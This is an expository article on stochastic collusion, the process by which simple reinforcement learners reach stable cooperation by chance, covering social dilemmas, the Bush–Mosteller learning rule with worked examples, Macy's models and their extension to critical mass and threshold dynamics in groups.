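# Stochastic collusion: how simple learners stumble into stable cooperation

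## Social dilemmas and learning from satisfaction

Stochastic collusion is a process through which trial-and-error learners reach lasting cooperation by chance. Each learner repeats actions that satisfied it and turns away from those that did not. When two such learners face a situation that tempts or frightens people out of cooperating, they usually spend some time exploiting and hurting each other. Occasionally they happen to make the same move at the same time, and a chance run of these matches can lead both to cooperate nearly every time. Since both are satisfied with the results of cooperation, neither has a reason to try anything else. Neither learner plans this or needs to understand it. The sociologist Michael Macy named the process in 1991. Flache and Macy (2006), in *Learning and Framing in Social Exchange*, describe it as an escape from a social trap by random walk.

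### Three dilemmas, four payoffs

A social dilemma is a game in which all players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but temptation or fear can undermine cooperation. In the smallest version, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and there are four possible payoffs. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (sucker). If both cooperate, each gets R (reward). If both defect, each gets P (punishment).

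Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, define a dilemma a little more strictly. They require that no two payoffs are equal and that T and R are both larger than either P or S. This means that each player wants the other to cooperate, whatever it intends to do itself.

A player may have two reasons to defect, greed and fear. Greed is present when T exceeds R, meaning that defecting against a cooperator yields more than cooperating with one. Fear is present when P exceeds S, meaning that cooperating alone yields less than mutual defection. Chicken has only greed, the Stag Hunt has only fear, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has both. Flache and Macy give the four payoffs the values 4, 3, 1 and 0, in the order each game requires.

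| Game | Order of payoffs | T | R | P | S | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | no | yes |

(A fourth order, R > T > S > P, has neither greed nor fear. Cooperating is then always the better move, so there is no dilemma.)

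Flache and Macy illustrate the differences with a work team that can earn a bonus. If the team gets the bonus only when every member makes a great effort, the game is a Stag Hunt. Each member is glad to work if the rest do, but worries about being the only one who does. If the effort of some members is enough, the game is Chicken. Each member would rather let the others do the work, but will work hard when the team is about to lose the bonus. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one person's effort improves the team's chances too little to be worthwhile for that person. Each member therefore has a reason to slack whatever the others do, yet all would rather work and get the bonus than slack and lose it.

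### What equilibrium analysis predicts

The standard tool for predicting play is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The payoffs in the table make it easy to find the equilibria of each game when it is played once.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player facing a cooperator gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Facing a defector, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and each player gets 1 when mutual cooperation would have given each 3. In Chicken, the best reply to a defector is to cooperate (1 against 0), and the best reply to a cooperator is to defect (4 against 3). If the players don't randomize, the equilibria are therefore the two outcomes in which one player defects and gets 4 while the other cooperates and gets 1. In the Stag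 Hunt, the best reply is always to match the other player, so mutual cooperation at 4 each and mutual defection at 1 each are both equilibria. Chicken and the Stag Hunt also have an equilibrium in which each player cooperates with probability one half. Both moves then have an expected payoff of 2, so neither player can gain by changing that probability.

So mutual cooperation is a one-shot equilibrium in only one of the three games, and even there it has rivals.

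Repeating a social dilemma can change how rational players act, but it doesn't yield a sharper prediction. Suppose two rational players play the Prisoner's Dilemma for a known number of rounds, and each knows the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Both defect in the last round because there are no later rounds to influence. Since they will defect then whatever happens earlier, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before either, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round, so they defect throughout. A small doubt about the other player can undermine this argument. Izquierdo (2008), in *Advancing Learning and Evolutionary Game Theory with an Application to Social Dilemmas*, cites a 1982 result by David Kreps and colleagues that rational players can sustain cooperation in the finite game if one of them sees even a small probability that the other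 plays tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move.

When nobody knows the last round in advance, the game has the opposite problem of too many equilibria. According to the "folk theorem" of game theory, any outcome of an infinitely repeated game can be a Nash equilibrium if the players care enough about the future and each gets at least its maximin, the largest payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the other does. The maximin is 1 in all three games above. A player secures it by defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, and by cooperating in Chicken. The equilibria of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can therefore include permanent defection at 1 a round, permanent cooperation at 3 a round, and many patterns in between. According to Izquierdo, orthodox theory explains little about how players would reach one of these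 equilibria rather than another.

In experiments, people find cooperation hard to establish, but they cooperate more than the classical analysis predicts. This does not prove that they are simple learners, since Izquierdo points out that a taste for fairness, or wrong guesses about what others want, would also make the prediction fail. The finding does make it reasonable to ask what happens if players infer nothing about each other and just react to outcomes.

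### From satisfied cats to satisfied players

The idea that past results shape behaviour is an old one in psychology. Edward Thorndike derived the law of effect from his studies of how animals learn, including cats that had to escape from boxes. Thorndike (1911) states in *Animal Intelligence* that when satisfaction accompanies or closely follows a response, the response becomes more firmly connected with the situation and so more likely when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection, and the greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change.

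Thorndike saw that this needed a definition of satisfaction, so he defined a satisfying state of affairs by behaviour, as one "which the animal does nothing to avoid". We can learn what satisfies an animal only by watching it, and what satisfies it may not be good for it. Thorndike's examples for humans are excitement, overeating and drink. The delay before the satisfying result also matters. If pressing the right button opened a box after one second, a cat would quickly form the habit, but if the box took five hundred seconds to open, the cat would almost certainly never do so.

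The law of effect assumes much less thought than equilibrium analysis does. For Flache and Macy, a central difference is that learners treat closeness in time as causation. A learner credits its own last action with whatever came next, even if the link is a coincidence. In a two-player game this misattribution is constant, because the other player's choice is half the cause of every payoff. Someone who cooperates and gets exploited learns that cooperating is bad, not that their partner is a cheat.

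To apply the law of effect to payoffs, we need to specify which payoffs count as satisfying. A second tradition, the theory of satisficing, offers a way to do this. In his Nobel lecture of 1978, the economist Herbert Simon described a decision maker who forms an aspiration as to how good an alternative it should find, searches, and takes the first one that meets it. He called this satisficing. In the classical picture, by contrast, a decision maker knows all the alternatives, computes what follows from each and chooses the best. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) still defines the term as Simon did, as a search for an alternative that meets an aspiration level, without optimizing.

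McSweeney, in *Introduction to A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, notes that Simon had already defined the aspiration level in a 1955 paper, as the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory. In Simon's example, the owner of a house for sale regards $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. The owner would rather have $25,000 than $16,000. But if offers arrive one at a time, and the owner must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, all that matters is which side of that boundary an offer falls on.

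Satisficing can sustain cooperation in a social dilemma. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma who gets 3 from mutual cooperation could get 4 by cheating. An optimizer would therefore cheat, but a satisficer whose aspiration level is 2 finds 3 good enough and keeps cooperating. Simon added that aspirations rise in a generous environment and fall in a harsh one. This would complicate the analysis, but the basic learning model keeps aspirations fixed.

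### The Bush–Mosteller rule

Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller published the mathematical form of the learning rule in 1955. Macy and fellow sociologist Andreas Flache later used the variant below in their simulations, given here as Izquierdo writes it. A player's entire strategy is a single probability of cooperating. Each round, it cooperates with that probability and otherwise defects, receives a payoff, and updates the probability in two steps.

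The first step turns the payoff into a stimulus, s. With A for the aspiration level:

s = (payoff − A) ÷ (largest absolute difference between any payoff and A)

The division keeps s between −1 and 1, with positive values meaning satisfaction and negative values dissatisfaction. The stimulus depends on the distances between the payoffs, whereas the one-shot prediction for the Prisoner's Dilemma depends only on their order. Adding the same amount to every payoff and to A leaves s unchanged, but raising A alone can turn a satisfying outcome into a dissatisfying one.

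The second step adjusts p, the probability of the move the player has just made:

new p = p + (1 − p)ls, if s is positive

new p = p + pls, if s is negative

Here l is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one outcome moves the probabilities. A satisfying outcome raises p by a fraction of the remaining distance to 1, (1 − p), and an unsatisfying one lowers it by a fraction of p itself. So p always stays between 0 and 1, and another satisfying outcome raises it only slightly when it is already high. The other move gets the remaining probability.

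Suppose a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma has A = 2 and l = 0.5, and is equally likely to cooperate or defect. An aspiration level of 2 is a natural starting point because it is the average of the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, which is what a player would expect to earn if both chose at random. The payoffs furthest from it, 4 and 0, are each 2 away, so the divisor is 2. The stimuli for T, R, P and S are therefore 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.

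If both players cooperate, the payoff is 3, the stimulus is 0.5, and the probability of cooperating rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.625. If both defect, the stimulus is −0.5, and the probability of *defecting* falls from 0.5 to 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.375. The probability of cooperating is then 0.625, the same as after mutual cooperation. The remaining cases are calculated the same way.

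| Own move | Other's move | Payoff | Stimulus | New probability of own move | New probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | −0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 |

Matching moves make both players more cooperative, even when both defect, because mutual defection disappoints them and pushes them to try something else. Mismatched moves make both players less cooperative, since the victim had a bad result from cooperating and the exploiter had a good one from defecting. A mismatch lowers the probability of cooperating by twice as much as a match raises it. All four outcomes are equally likely at the start, so the average probability of cooperating after one round is 0.4375, below its starting value. On average, this pair therefore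 drifts away from cooperation and needs luck to move toward it.

The other two games use the same learning rule but arrange the payoffs differently. In Chicken, mutual defection gives each player 0, the strongest possible punishment, so one round of it raises the probability of cooperating from 0.5 to 0.75. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation gives each player 4, the strongest possible reward, and has the same effect. In all three games, with A = 2, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both players. If both were certain to cooperate, they would keep cooperating, which Macy and Flache call a self-reinforcing equilibrium.

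### What the players do not know

The learner's arithmetic uses only its own choice and payoff, its current probability, its aspiration level and the largest distance a payoff could lie from that level. The table includes the other player's move only to help the reader follow what happened. The learner needs no information about whether it is playing a game or whether another player exists. Even tit for tat, a very simple strategy, requires more information, because it depends on the other player's last move.

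Because its players have so little information, the model is believable only in some settings. According to Izquierdo and colleagues, the evidence for reinforcement learning in strategic settings is best for animals with limited reasoning and for people who see only their own payoffs and may not realize that anyone else is involved. Many people who know they are in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma learn to cooperate, but most of the simple reinforcement models that experimenters had fitted to laboratory games predicted that they would not. In 2001, Ido Erev and Alvin Roth attributed this failure to the models' reinforcing single moves, and they explained the data better by reinforcing whole strategies, including tit for tat. The Bush–Mosteller player also learns only single moves, but it can still reach cooperation if its aspiration level is high enough that mutual defection disappoints it and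 low enough that mutual cooperation satisfies it.

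## How two learners wander into cooperation, 1965 to 1991

Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah described a simpler kind of satisfaction-driven player in their 1965 book *Prisoner's Dilemma*. They modelled repeated play as a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state. The states are the four possible outcomes of a round. If each player is satisfied only when the other cooperates, and satisfied players repeat their moves, then mutual cooperation is an absorbing state, which the pair never leave once they enter it.

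The other three outcomes leave at least one player dissatisfied. Suppose first that a dissatisfied player always switches. After mutual defection, both players switch, so they cooperate in the next round. If one cooperates while the other defects, only the cooperator is dissatisfied. It switches to defection, so both defect, and one round later both cooperate. The pair therefore reaches the absorbing state within two rounds.

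Reaching cooperation takes much longer if a dissatisfied player hesitates, switching only with probability q. Even in this small model, a pair can get from mutual defection to mutual cooperation only when both players happen to switch in the same round, which has probability q². If just one switches, that player earns 0, and the pair can't try again until that player has gone back to defecting. The average number of rounds from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is (3 − 2q) ÷ q², which is 8 rounds when q is 0.5 and 280 when q is 0.1.

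In the chain, cooperation implausibly becomes permanent after a single round of mutual cooperation, even between players who were exploiting each other a moment earlier. The Bush–Mosteller model is more gradual, since a satisfying round only makes the same move more likely next time. Rapoport and Chammah also applied that model to the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Macy later built on their application.

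### Macy's two papers

When Macy took up the problem in the late 1980s, the leading explanations of cooperation in the repeated game relied on either rational players or evolution. The best-known evolutionary work was Robert Axelrod's computer tournament, in which tit for tat outperformed more predatory strategies. Macy (1989), in *Walking out of Social Traps*, accepted this research's main insight, that cooperation rests on reciprocity, but objected that its models of optimization assumed too much. As Flache and Macy point out, strategies in evolutionary models compete between individuals, so behaviour changes when some individuals replace others. This makes the models poorly suited to explaining how people in a single relationship, such as two business partners who keep disappointing each other, might change their own behaviour.

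Macy proposed treating reciprocity as operant conditioning, in which consequences make a behaviour more or less frequent. Reciprocity rewards cooperation and punishes defection. Two Bush–Mosteller learners don't do this on purpose, but whenever they happen to make the same move, they in effect reward each other's cooperation or punish each other's defection. Macy's model showed that players who didn't understand the structure of their relationship could leave a social trap by random walk.

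Macy's 1991 paper, *Learning to Cooperate: Stochastic and Tacit Collusion in Social Exchange*, gave the process its name. Tacit collusion, the other term in the title, is an older term from economics for sellers keeping their profits high without an explicit agreement. Green, Marshall and Marx (2013), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*, give examples of market conditions in which sellers can do this without communicating. In the usual account, each seller understands the situation and holds back because it expects its rivals to retaliate. In stochastic collusion, the players also don't communicate, but they don't understand the situation or expect retaliation. They reach cooperation by luck and keep cooperating because they are satisfied.

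Soon afterwards, Kraines and Kraines studied a related family of strategies in *Learning to cooperate with Pavlov* (1993). Their "Pavlovian" players also adjust to reward and punishment, much as many animals do, and reach mutual cooperation against a wide variety of opponents. The general idea therefore doesn't depend on the details of the Bush–Mosteller equations.

### How a run of matches builds cooperation

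Take again the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, an aspiration level of 2 and a learning rate of 0.5. Call a round a match if both players make the same move and a mismatch if they don't. With p now standing for a player's probability of cooperating, the whole learning process reduces to two rules:

after a match, new p = p + (1 − p) ÷ 4

after a mismatch, new p = p ÷ 2

The first rule holds for both kinds of match. Mutual cooperation has a stimulus of 0.5, which the learning rate halves to 0.25, so p rises by a quarter of its distance to 1. Mutual defection has a stimulus of −0.5, so the probability of defecting falls by a quarter. That probability equals the distance from p to 1, so p again rises by a quarter of that distance. In a mismatch, the player who cooperated gets the strongest punishment, which halves its p. The player who defected gets the strongest reward, so its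 probability of defecting rises by half the remaining distance to 1. That distance equals p, so its p also halves.

Since both players always apply the same rule, their probabilities stay equal if they start equal. If they start different, each match shrinks the difference by a quarter and each mismatch shrinks it by half, so the probabilities soon become nearly equal. We can therefore track both players with a single number.

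The table gives two possible histories, both starting at p = 0.5.

| Round | Lucky run | p afterwards | Unlucky run | p afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both defect | 0.625 | Mismatch | 0.250 |
| 2 | Both cooperate | 0.719 | Both defect | 0.438 |
| 3 | Both cooperate | 0.789 | Both cooperate | 0.578 |
| 4 | Both cooperate | 0.842 | Mismatch | 0.289 |
| 5 | Both cooperate | 0.881 | Both defect | 0.467 |
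| 6 | Both cooperate | 0.911 | Mismatch | 0.233 |

The unlucky pair matches in three of six rounds and still ends up far below its starting point, because a mismatch lowers p by more than a match raises it unless p is already low. The lucky pair needs six matches in a row, which has a probability of about 6 percent, counting matches of either kind.

The lucky run would be much less likely if the chance of a match stayed at one half. When both players cooperate with the same probability p, the chance that they match is p² + (1 − p)². This is smallest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.5, and it grows as p moves away in either direction. Passing 0.5 matters because every match above it raises p and so makes another match more likely. In the lucky run, the chances of a match in the six rounds are 0.50, 0.53, 0.60, 0.67, 0.73 and 0.79. Below 0.5 the effect reverses. A pair at 0.25 has a 0.63 chance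 of matching, mostly because both are likely to defect. If they match, p rises to 0.44, and the chance of a second match drops to 0.51.

Success remains fragile for some time. After ten matches in a row from the start, p is 0.97, but one mismatch would cut it to 0.49. A mismatch always leaves the pair at 0.5 or below. Three matches in a row, though, are enough to bring a pair back above 0.5 from any starting point.

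A run of matches can become permanent even though p never quite reaches 1. Each match removes a quarter of the remaining distance to 1, so the chance of a mismatch shrinks fast enough that its sum over all future rounds is finite. The chance of never mismatching again, which is the product of the probabilities of matching in each later round, is therefore above zero. For a pair at p = 0.5, it is about 3 percent. It rises to about 39 percent after five straight matches and about 80 percent after ten.

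### The self-correcting equilibrium

Most attempts fail, and between attempts the pair hovers around a state that Macy and Flache later called a self-correcting equilibrium. We can find it by calculating the expected motion, which is the average change in the players' probabilities from a given state. With equal probabilities, a match has probability p² + (1 − p)² and raises p by (1 − p) ÷ 4. A mismatch has probability 2p(1 − p) and lowers p by p ÷ 2. So:

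expected change = [p² + (1 − p)²] × (1 − p) ÷ 4 − 2p(1 − p) × p ÷ 2

This simplifies to:

expected change = (1 − p)(1 − 2p − 2p²) ÷ 4

The expected change is zero at p = 1, where both players are certain to cooperate. It is also zero when 2p² + 2p − 1 = 0, and the only solution between 0 and 1 is p = (√3 − 1) ÷ 2, or about 0.366. Izquierdo and colleagues give the same point, rounded to 0.37 for each player. A different learning rate would multiply the whole expression by a constant, which would change the size of the average movement but not where it stops.

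If p is below 0.366, the average movement is upward (at p = 0.2 it is about +0.10 a round). If p is between 0.366 and 1, the average movement is downward (at p = 0.5 it is about −0.06). Departures in either direction therefore tend to correct themselves. Macy and Flache's definition, which Izquierdo and colleagues quote, has two conditions. The expected change must be zero, and both punishment and reward must have a positive probability. The second condition rules out p = 1, where nobody ever receives a punishment. (Neither condition guarantees that small departures really do correct themselves, and Izquierdo and colleagues later tightened the definition for that reason.)

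The players keep changing their behavior even at the equilibrium, p = 0.366. There, they mismatch 46 percent of the time, both defect 40 percent of the time and both cooperate 13 percent of the time. Whichever move a player makes, there is a 63 percent chance that the other defects and the player is disappointed with the payoff. Mutual defection makes a player more likely to cooperate, but when it does, it usually meets a defector, which pushes it back toward defection. The defector earns 4 and becomes more likely to defect, until it meets another defector. In the next round, p moves from 0.366 either up to 0.52 or down to 0.18.

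The average payoff in this state is about 1.73, which is more than the 1 from permanent mutual defection but less than the aspiration level of 2. Macy, Benard and Flache (2017), in *Learning*, use the word "dissatisficing" for the way unsatisfied players return to alternatives with even worse results. Cooperating with a probable defector is an example, since defecting would earn one point more whatever the other player did. A calculating player would notice this and stop cooperating, but the learners don't notice, so they keep changing their choices and have a chance to leave this state.

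The learners have to escape the trap against the average drift. Even at p = 0.9, a pair has an 82 percent chance of matching and rising to 0.925, and an 18 percent chance of mismatching and falling to 0.45. The expected next value is about 0.84, below 0.9, because the rare falls are much larger than the frequent gains. Expected motion therefore describes the trap well but is a poor guide to the escape, which depends on the particular sequence of moves a pair happens to make.

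At the self-correcting equilibrium, the chance that an endless run of matches starts in the next round is a little under 2 percent. This escape from the equilibrium is three times as likely to begin with mutual defection as with mutual cooperation. The learning rate also matters, because at a rate of 0.5 a single match raises each player's probability of cooperating from 0.366 to above 0.5, whereas slower learners would need several matches.

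### Comparison with Nash equilibrium

In the example, the only self-reinforcing equilibrium is mutual cooperation with p = 1 for both players. Izquierdo and colleagues describe such an equilibrium as a state that players can't leave and that attracts them from nearby, because players who are nearly certain to cooperate will probably produce the satisfying outcome again and move even closer to the equilibrium.

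Whether an outcome is a Nash equilibrium depends on whether any player could have earned more by acting differently, while whether it is a self-reinforcing equilibrium depends on whether each player's payoff satisfies their aspiration level. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with an aspiration level of 2, mutual cooperation is self-reinforcing because both players are satisfied, but it is not a Nash equilibrium because each could gain by defecting. The reverse is true of mutual defection, which is a Nash equilibrium but not self-reinforcing.

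In Chicken, the outcomes in which one player defects and the other cooperates are Nash equilibria, but the cooperator gets only 1 and so has a reason to change its behaviour. Mutual cooperation in the Stag Hunt is also a Nash equilibrium, and it gives neither player a reason to change. Rational players might also reach this outcome, but the learners reach it without considering that defecting would give them a lower payoff.

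The self-correcting equilibrium is even further from a Nash equilibrium. Players can randomize in a Nash equilibrium, as they do in one equilibrium of Chicken, but only if both moves give them the same expected payoff. When the other player cooperates with probability 0.366, defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma earns 2.10 on average and cooperating earns 1.10, so each player could gain at once by always defecting. The pair stays near this state because reinforcement in one direction balances reinforcement in the other.

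According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a common view is that the game illustrates a conflict between individual and group rationality, because people who rationally pursue their own interests may all do worse than people who act against theirs. Two satisfied learners fit this description, since each earns 3 a round, while two one-shot optimizers earn 1 each. Macy and colleagues suggest that settling for a good enough result may get players out of a poor equilibrium more effectively than a cleverer rule, such as occasionally testing whether they can get away with cheating. But the learners' cooperation is secure only because neither ever makes that test. A player who defected once by accident would receive 4, the strongest possible reward.

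### Does repeated-game theory already explain cooperation?

A game theorist could object that this comparison is unfair. The learners play many rounds, so they should be compared with rational players in a repeated game, who can also cooperate. Flache and Macy give the standard argument that players who care enough about the future resist cheating because they expect the other player to retaliate and end a profitable relationship.

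Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, and values a payoff in the next round at a fraction d of the same payoff now. With the payoffs used here, cooperating forever is worth 3 ÷ (1 − d). Defecting gives 4 immediately and 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + d ÷ (1 − d). Cooperating is at least as good when d is one third or more, so even quite impatient players can sustain cooperation without any random walk.

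This is correct, so mutual cooperation in a long relationship shouldn't be called irrational. But the folk theorem also allows permanent defection as an equilibrium. The calculation shows that cooperation can last once both players expect it and expect retaliation for cheating, but it doesn't explain where these expectations came from. Macy and colleagues reply that players could not learn all of the many equilibria of a repeated game. A learning model starts from a definite state and gives the probability of every next step, so we can use it to estimate which outcomes players are likely to reach and how long they will take.

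The learning model explains how players reach cooperation better than it explains why they reach that outcome rather than another. In the example, cooperation is the only self-reinforcing equilibrium because the aspiration level lies between 1 and 3. If it were 0.5, mutual defection would also satisfy both players, and they could get stuck there. The question of which equilibrium players choose has become the question of what satisfies them. This may be an improvement, since an experimenter could try to measure aspirations, but the model doesn't explain them.

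The two accounts are also closer than they first appear. Suppose a player abandons the learning rule and always defects against a learner with the settings above. Both actions then disappoint the learner, so it keeps switching between them and cooperates about 40 percent of the time. The defector averages about 2.2 a round, which is much more than the learner gets but less than the 3 that each got from cooperation. A patient player therefore does worse by always defecting, even though the learner has made no threat and doesn't know that anyone has cheated. The learner's ordinary reaction to bad results provides some of the deterrence that deliberate retaliation provides in the rational account.

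Experiments with people support parts of the learning account. When Rapoport and Chammah had pairs play the Prisoner's Dilemma for a long time, average cooperation typically fell at first and rose later. A population of these learners should show the same pattern, because their cooperation drifts down from 0.5 toward 0.366 and the average then recovers as more pairs lock into cooperation. Flache and Macy present a simulated pair that defects frequently between rounds 20 and 60 and still recovers, but they acknowledge that the learning account poorly fits other experiments, in which cooperation declined steadily. They think those results fit better with a rival theory, in which too many violations permanently destroy the players' sense of obligation.

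Pairs also differed in ways the averages don't show. Rapoport and Chammah found that players typically locked into either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Learners with an aspiration level of 2 can lock into only mutual cooperation, because they never come to accept the payoff of 1 for mutual defection.

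## Groups, thresholds and critical mass, 1990 to 2001

Two learners can stumble into cooperation because two players often make the same move by accident, but this happens much less often in larger groups. Macy and Flache later called this difficulty "coordination complexity", meaning the number of players and moves that must match by chance before cooperation sustains itself. Macy had already addressed the problem in two papers in the *American Sociological Review*, which rely on the fact that a group can often succeed without everyone taking part.

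### The odds in larger groups

Suppose each of N players cooperates with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that they all make the same move is:

p^N + (1 − p)^N

At p = 0.5 this equals 2^(1 − N), which is 1 in 2 for a pair, 1 in 4 for three players, 1 in 16 for five and 1 in 512 for ten. Players also need more than one unanimous round. The pair in the earlier example, starting at p = 0.5, has a 16 percent chance of matching three times in a row. If unanimous rounds raised p by the same steps in a group of ten, the group's chance of doing so would be about 1 in 1.5 million.

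Many collective goods don't require unanimity, though. A threshold good is provided once enough people contribute, whoever they are. The table gives the chance of meeting three requirements in a single round.

| Players | All make the same move (p = 0.5) | At least five contribute (p = 0.2) | At least half contribute (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 37% | 0.3% |
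| 50 | practically 0 | 98% | 0.0002% |

A larger group is much more likely to find enough contributors if five are enough whatever the group's size, but much less likely if half the members have to contribute.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson claimed that large groups are worse at serving their common interests, because each member gets a smaller share of the benefit and makes less difference to the result. Oliver (1993), in *Formal Models of Collective Action*, objects that models produce a group-size effect only when modellers build one into the assumptions. Large groups do badly if the model divides the benefit by the number of members, but do well if the benefit depends on the raw number of contributors.

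The key factor is a good's jointness of supply, the extent to which its cost stays the same when more people enjoy it. Court rulings can have high jointness of supply. *A Theory of the Critical Mass* (Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira, 1985) gives the example of the 1954 decision that outlawed segregated schools in the United States. A civil rights organisation's lawyers and a few complainants won that ruling for everyone.

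### From contributions to a public good

Oliver and colleagues also argued that collective action depends on the production function, the curve that relates contributions to the amount of the good. In their pothole example, the first call to city hall from a middle-class neighbourhood gives a 0.4 chance of a repair, the second raises it to 0.7 and the third to 0.8, so each call adds less than the one before. In a poor neighbourhood with little political influence, the first twenty calls raise the chance only to 0.01 and the next twenty to 0.1, but twenty more raise it to 0.9. An S-shaped production function combines the two patterns, so early contributions add little, middle ones add a lot and late ones add little.

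The critical mass is the small part of a group that makes large contributions while most members do little or nothing. When early contributions matter most, the critical mass may provide the good while everyone else free rides. When early contributions achieve little, it contributes enough at the start to make it worthwhile for others to join in.

The people in this theory know the production function, see what others have already given, and contribute if the expected benefit is worth the cost. In *Learning Theory and the Logic of Critical Mass* (1990), Macy replaced them with Bush–Mosteller learners, who repeatedly chose whether to contribute. The production function was an S-shaped logistic curve. According to Oliver, Macy varied both the jointness of supply and the baseline, which is how well or badly off members are when nobody contributes. Most models set the payoff for doing nothing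 at zero, but Macy could make it unpleasant enough to drive people to try something else.

### How a group splits into contributors and free riders

An example with invented numbers shows how such a model works. Ten members share a good whose level, with k contributors, is:

L = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(5 − k))

Every member receives 10 × L, contributing costs 3, and everyone's aspiration level is 4.

| Contributors | Level of the good | Free rider's payoff | Contributor's payoff | Who is satisfied |
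|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | – | nobody |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1.2 | −1.8 | nobody |
| 5 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 2.0 | free riders |
| 6 | 0.73 | 7.3 | 4.3 | everybody |
| 8 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 6.5 | everybody |
| 10 | 0.99 | – | 6.9 | everybody |

With four contributors or fewer, everyone is dissatisfied. Those who contributed become less likely to do so again and the others become more likely to contribute, so the group keeps experimenting. Once six or more happen to contribute in the same round, everyone is satisfied and becomes more likely to repeat the same move. If each of the ten members contributes with probability 0.5, six or more contribute in 38 percent of rounds, and all ten in only 0.1 percent.

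Any fixed set of six or more contributors is a self-reinforcing equilibrium. There are 386 such sets, and only one includes the whole group. None is a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, because each contribution costs 3 and raises the contributor's own benefit by at most 2.3.

Macy's simulations produced the same kind of division. Oliver reports that when jointness of supply was high, enough learners were almost certain to try contributing at the same time eventually. At first they took turns at random, which in effect shared the costs. Over time the group divided into permanent contributors and permanent free riders. The free riders were better off, but the contributors were doing so much better than before that they kept contributing.

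When jointness of supply was low, the learners' attempts to contribute went unrewarded, so they didn't repeat them. In the example, suppose the same total benefit had to be divided among twenty members, so each got at most 5. A contributor would then net less than 2 even if everybody happened to contribute, which would not be enough to satisfy them.

So the end state in a group is less equal than the one two learners reach in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It also differs from the end state in Natalie Glance and Bernardo Huberman's 1993 model, where groups also escape a poor equilibrium by chance. Oliver points out that when cooperation and defection are equally good in that model, the whole group keeps switching between them instead of dividing the work.

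Free riders may make collective behaviour more durable. In Centola's (2013) mathematical model, described in *A Simple Model of Stability in Critical Mass Dynamics*, behaviour lasted much longer when the incentives to participate allowed some free riding than when they led everyone to participate.

### Chain reactions

In the 1990 model, cooperation depends on enough members happening to contribute at about the same time. Macy's next paper on groups, *Chains of Cooperation* (1991), let members react to each other. It built on the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 model, in which each person has a threshold, the share of the group that must already be taking part before that person joins.

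In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) return to Granovetter's best-known example, a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and the chain continues until all 100 are taking part. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the chain would stop after the first person, even though the crowd's average threshold would be almost the same.

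Macy made the thresholds probabilistic and let the members learn. According to Oliver, groups at first did nothing because acting brought little reward. The bad consequences of inaction then accumulated until the group reached a critical state in which one random contributor could set off the rest. Macy also compared members who decided all at once with members who decided in turn, and tested the results under a wide range of assumptions.

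This makes coordination much simpler, because only the first few members have to contribute by chance and the rest can follow. But members must be able to see how many others are taking part, which is more than they needed to know in the two-player model.

Macy and Evtushenko later found that chance can start a cascade without any learning. They gave each member a small probability of acting before the threshold was met, or of failing to act afterwards. The average error rate was about 3 percent in one of their main settings. These errors alone could start a cascade in groups with too few people willing to go first, and the effects of chance were stronger in larger groups.

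### Networks, shared dates and the pull of friendship

People usually see only part of a group, so a chain reaction also depends on who is connected to whom. Someone ready to follow may not know the people who have already joined. When Macy ran the 1991 model on sparse networks, chain reactions needed ties that bridged socially distant parts of the group.

A shared date could help people act together even if they can't observe each other. Suppose a group of 100 needs 20 contributors at once, and each member contributes in one round out of ten on average. If they choose their rounds independently, the chance of reaching 20 in a given round is 0.2 percent. Now suppose an anniversary every tenth round raises everyone's probability of contributing to 0.3, while their probability in the other nine rounds falls enough to keep the average the same. The chance of reaching 20 on the anniversary is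 then 99 percent, because more of their contributions coincide. The protesters who gathered in Leipzig every Monday in 1989 had a regular date of this kind. This fits Oliver's reading of Macy's work, that adaptive learners above all need something to synchronise their actions.

In 1996, Flache and Macy simulated groups whose members could exchange approval as well as contribute to a common good. They found that close ties could make the group fail, even though friends can reward each other for contributing and shame each other for shirking. Oliver and Marwell's *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?* (2001) summarises the result as members becoming more interested in trading approval with each other than in pressing each other to contribute.

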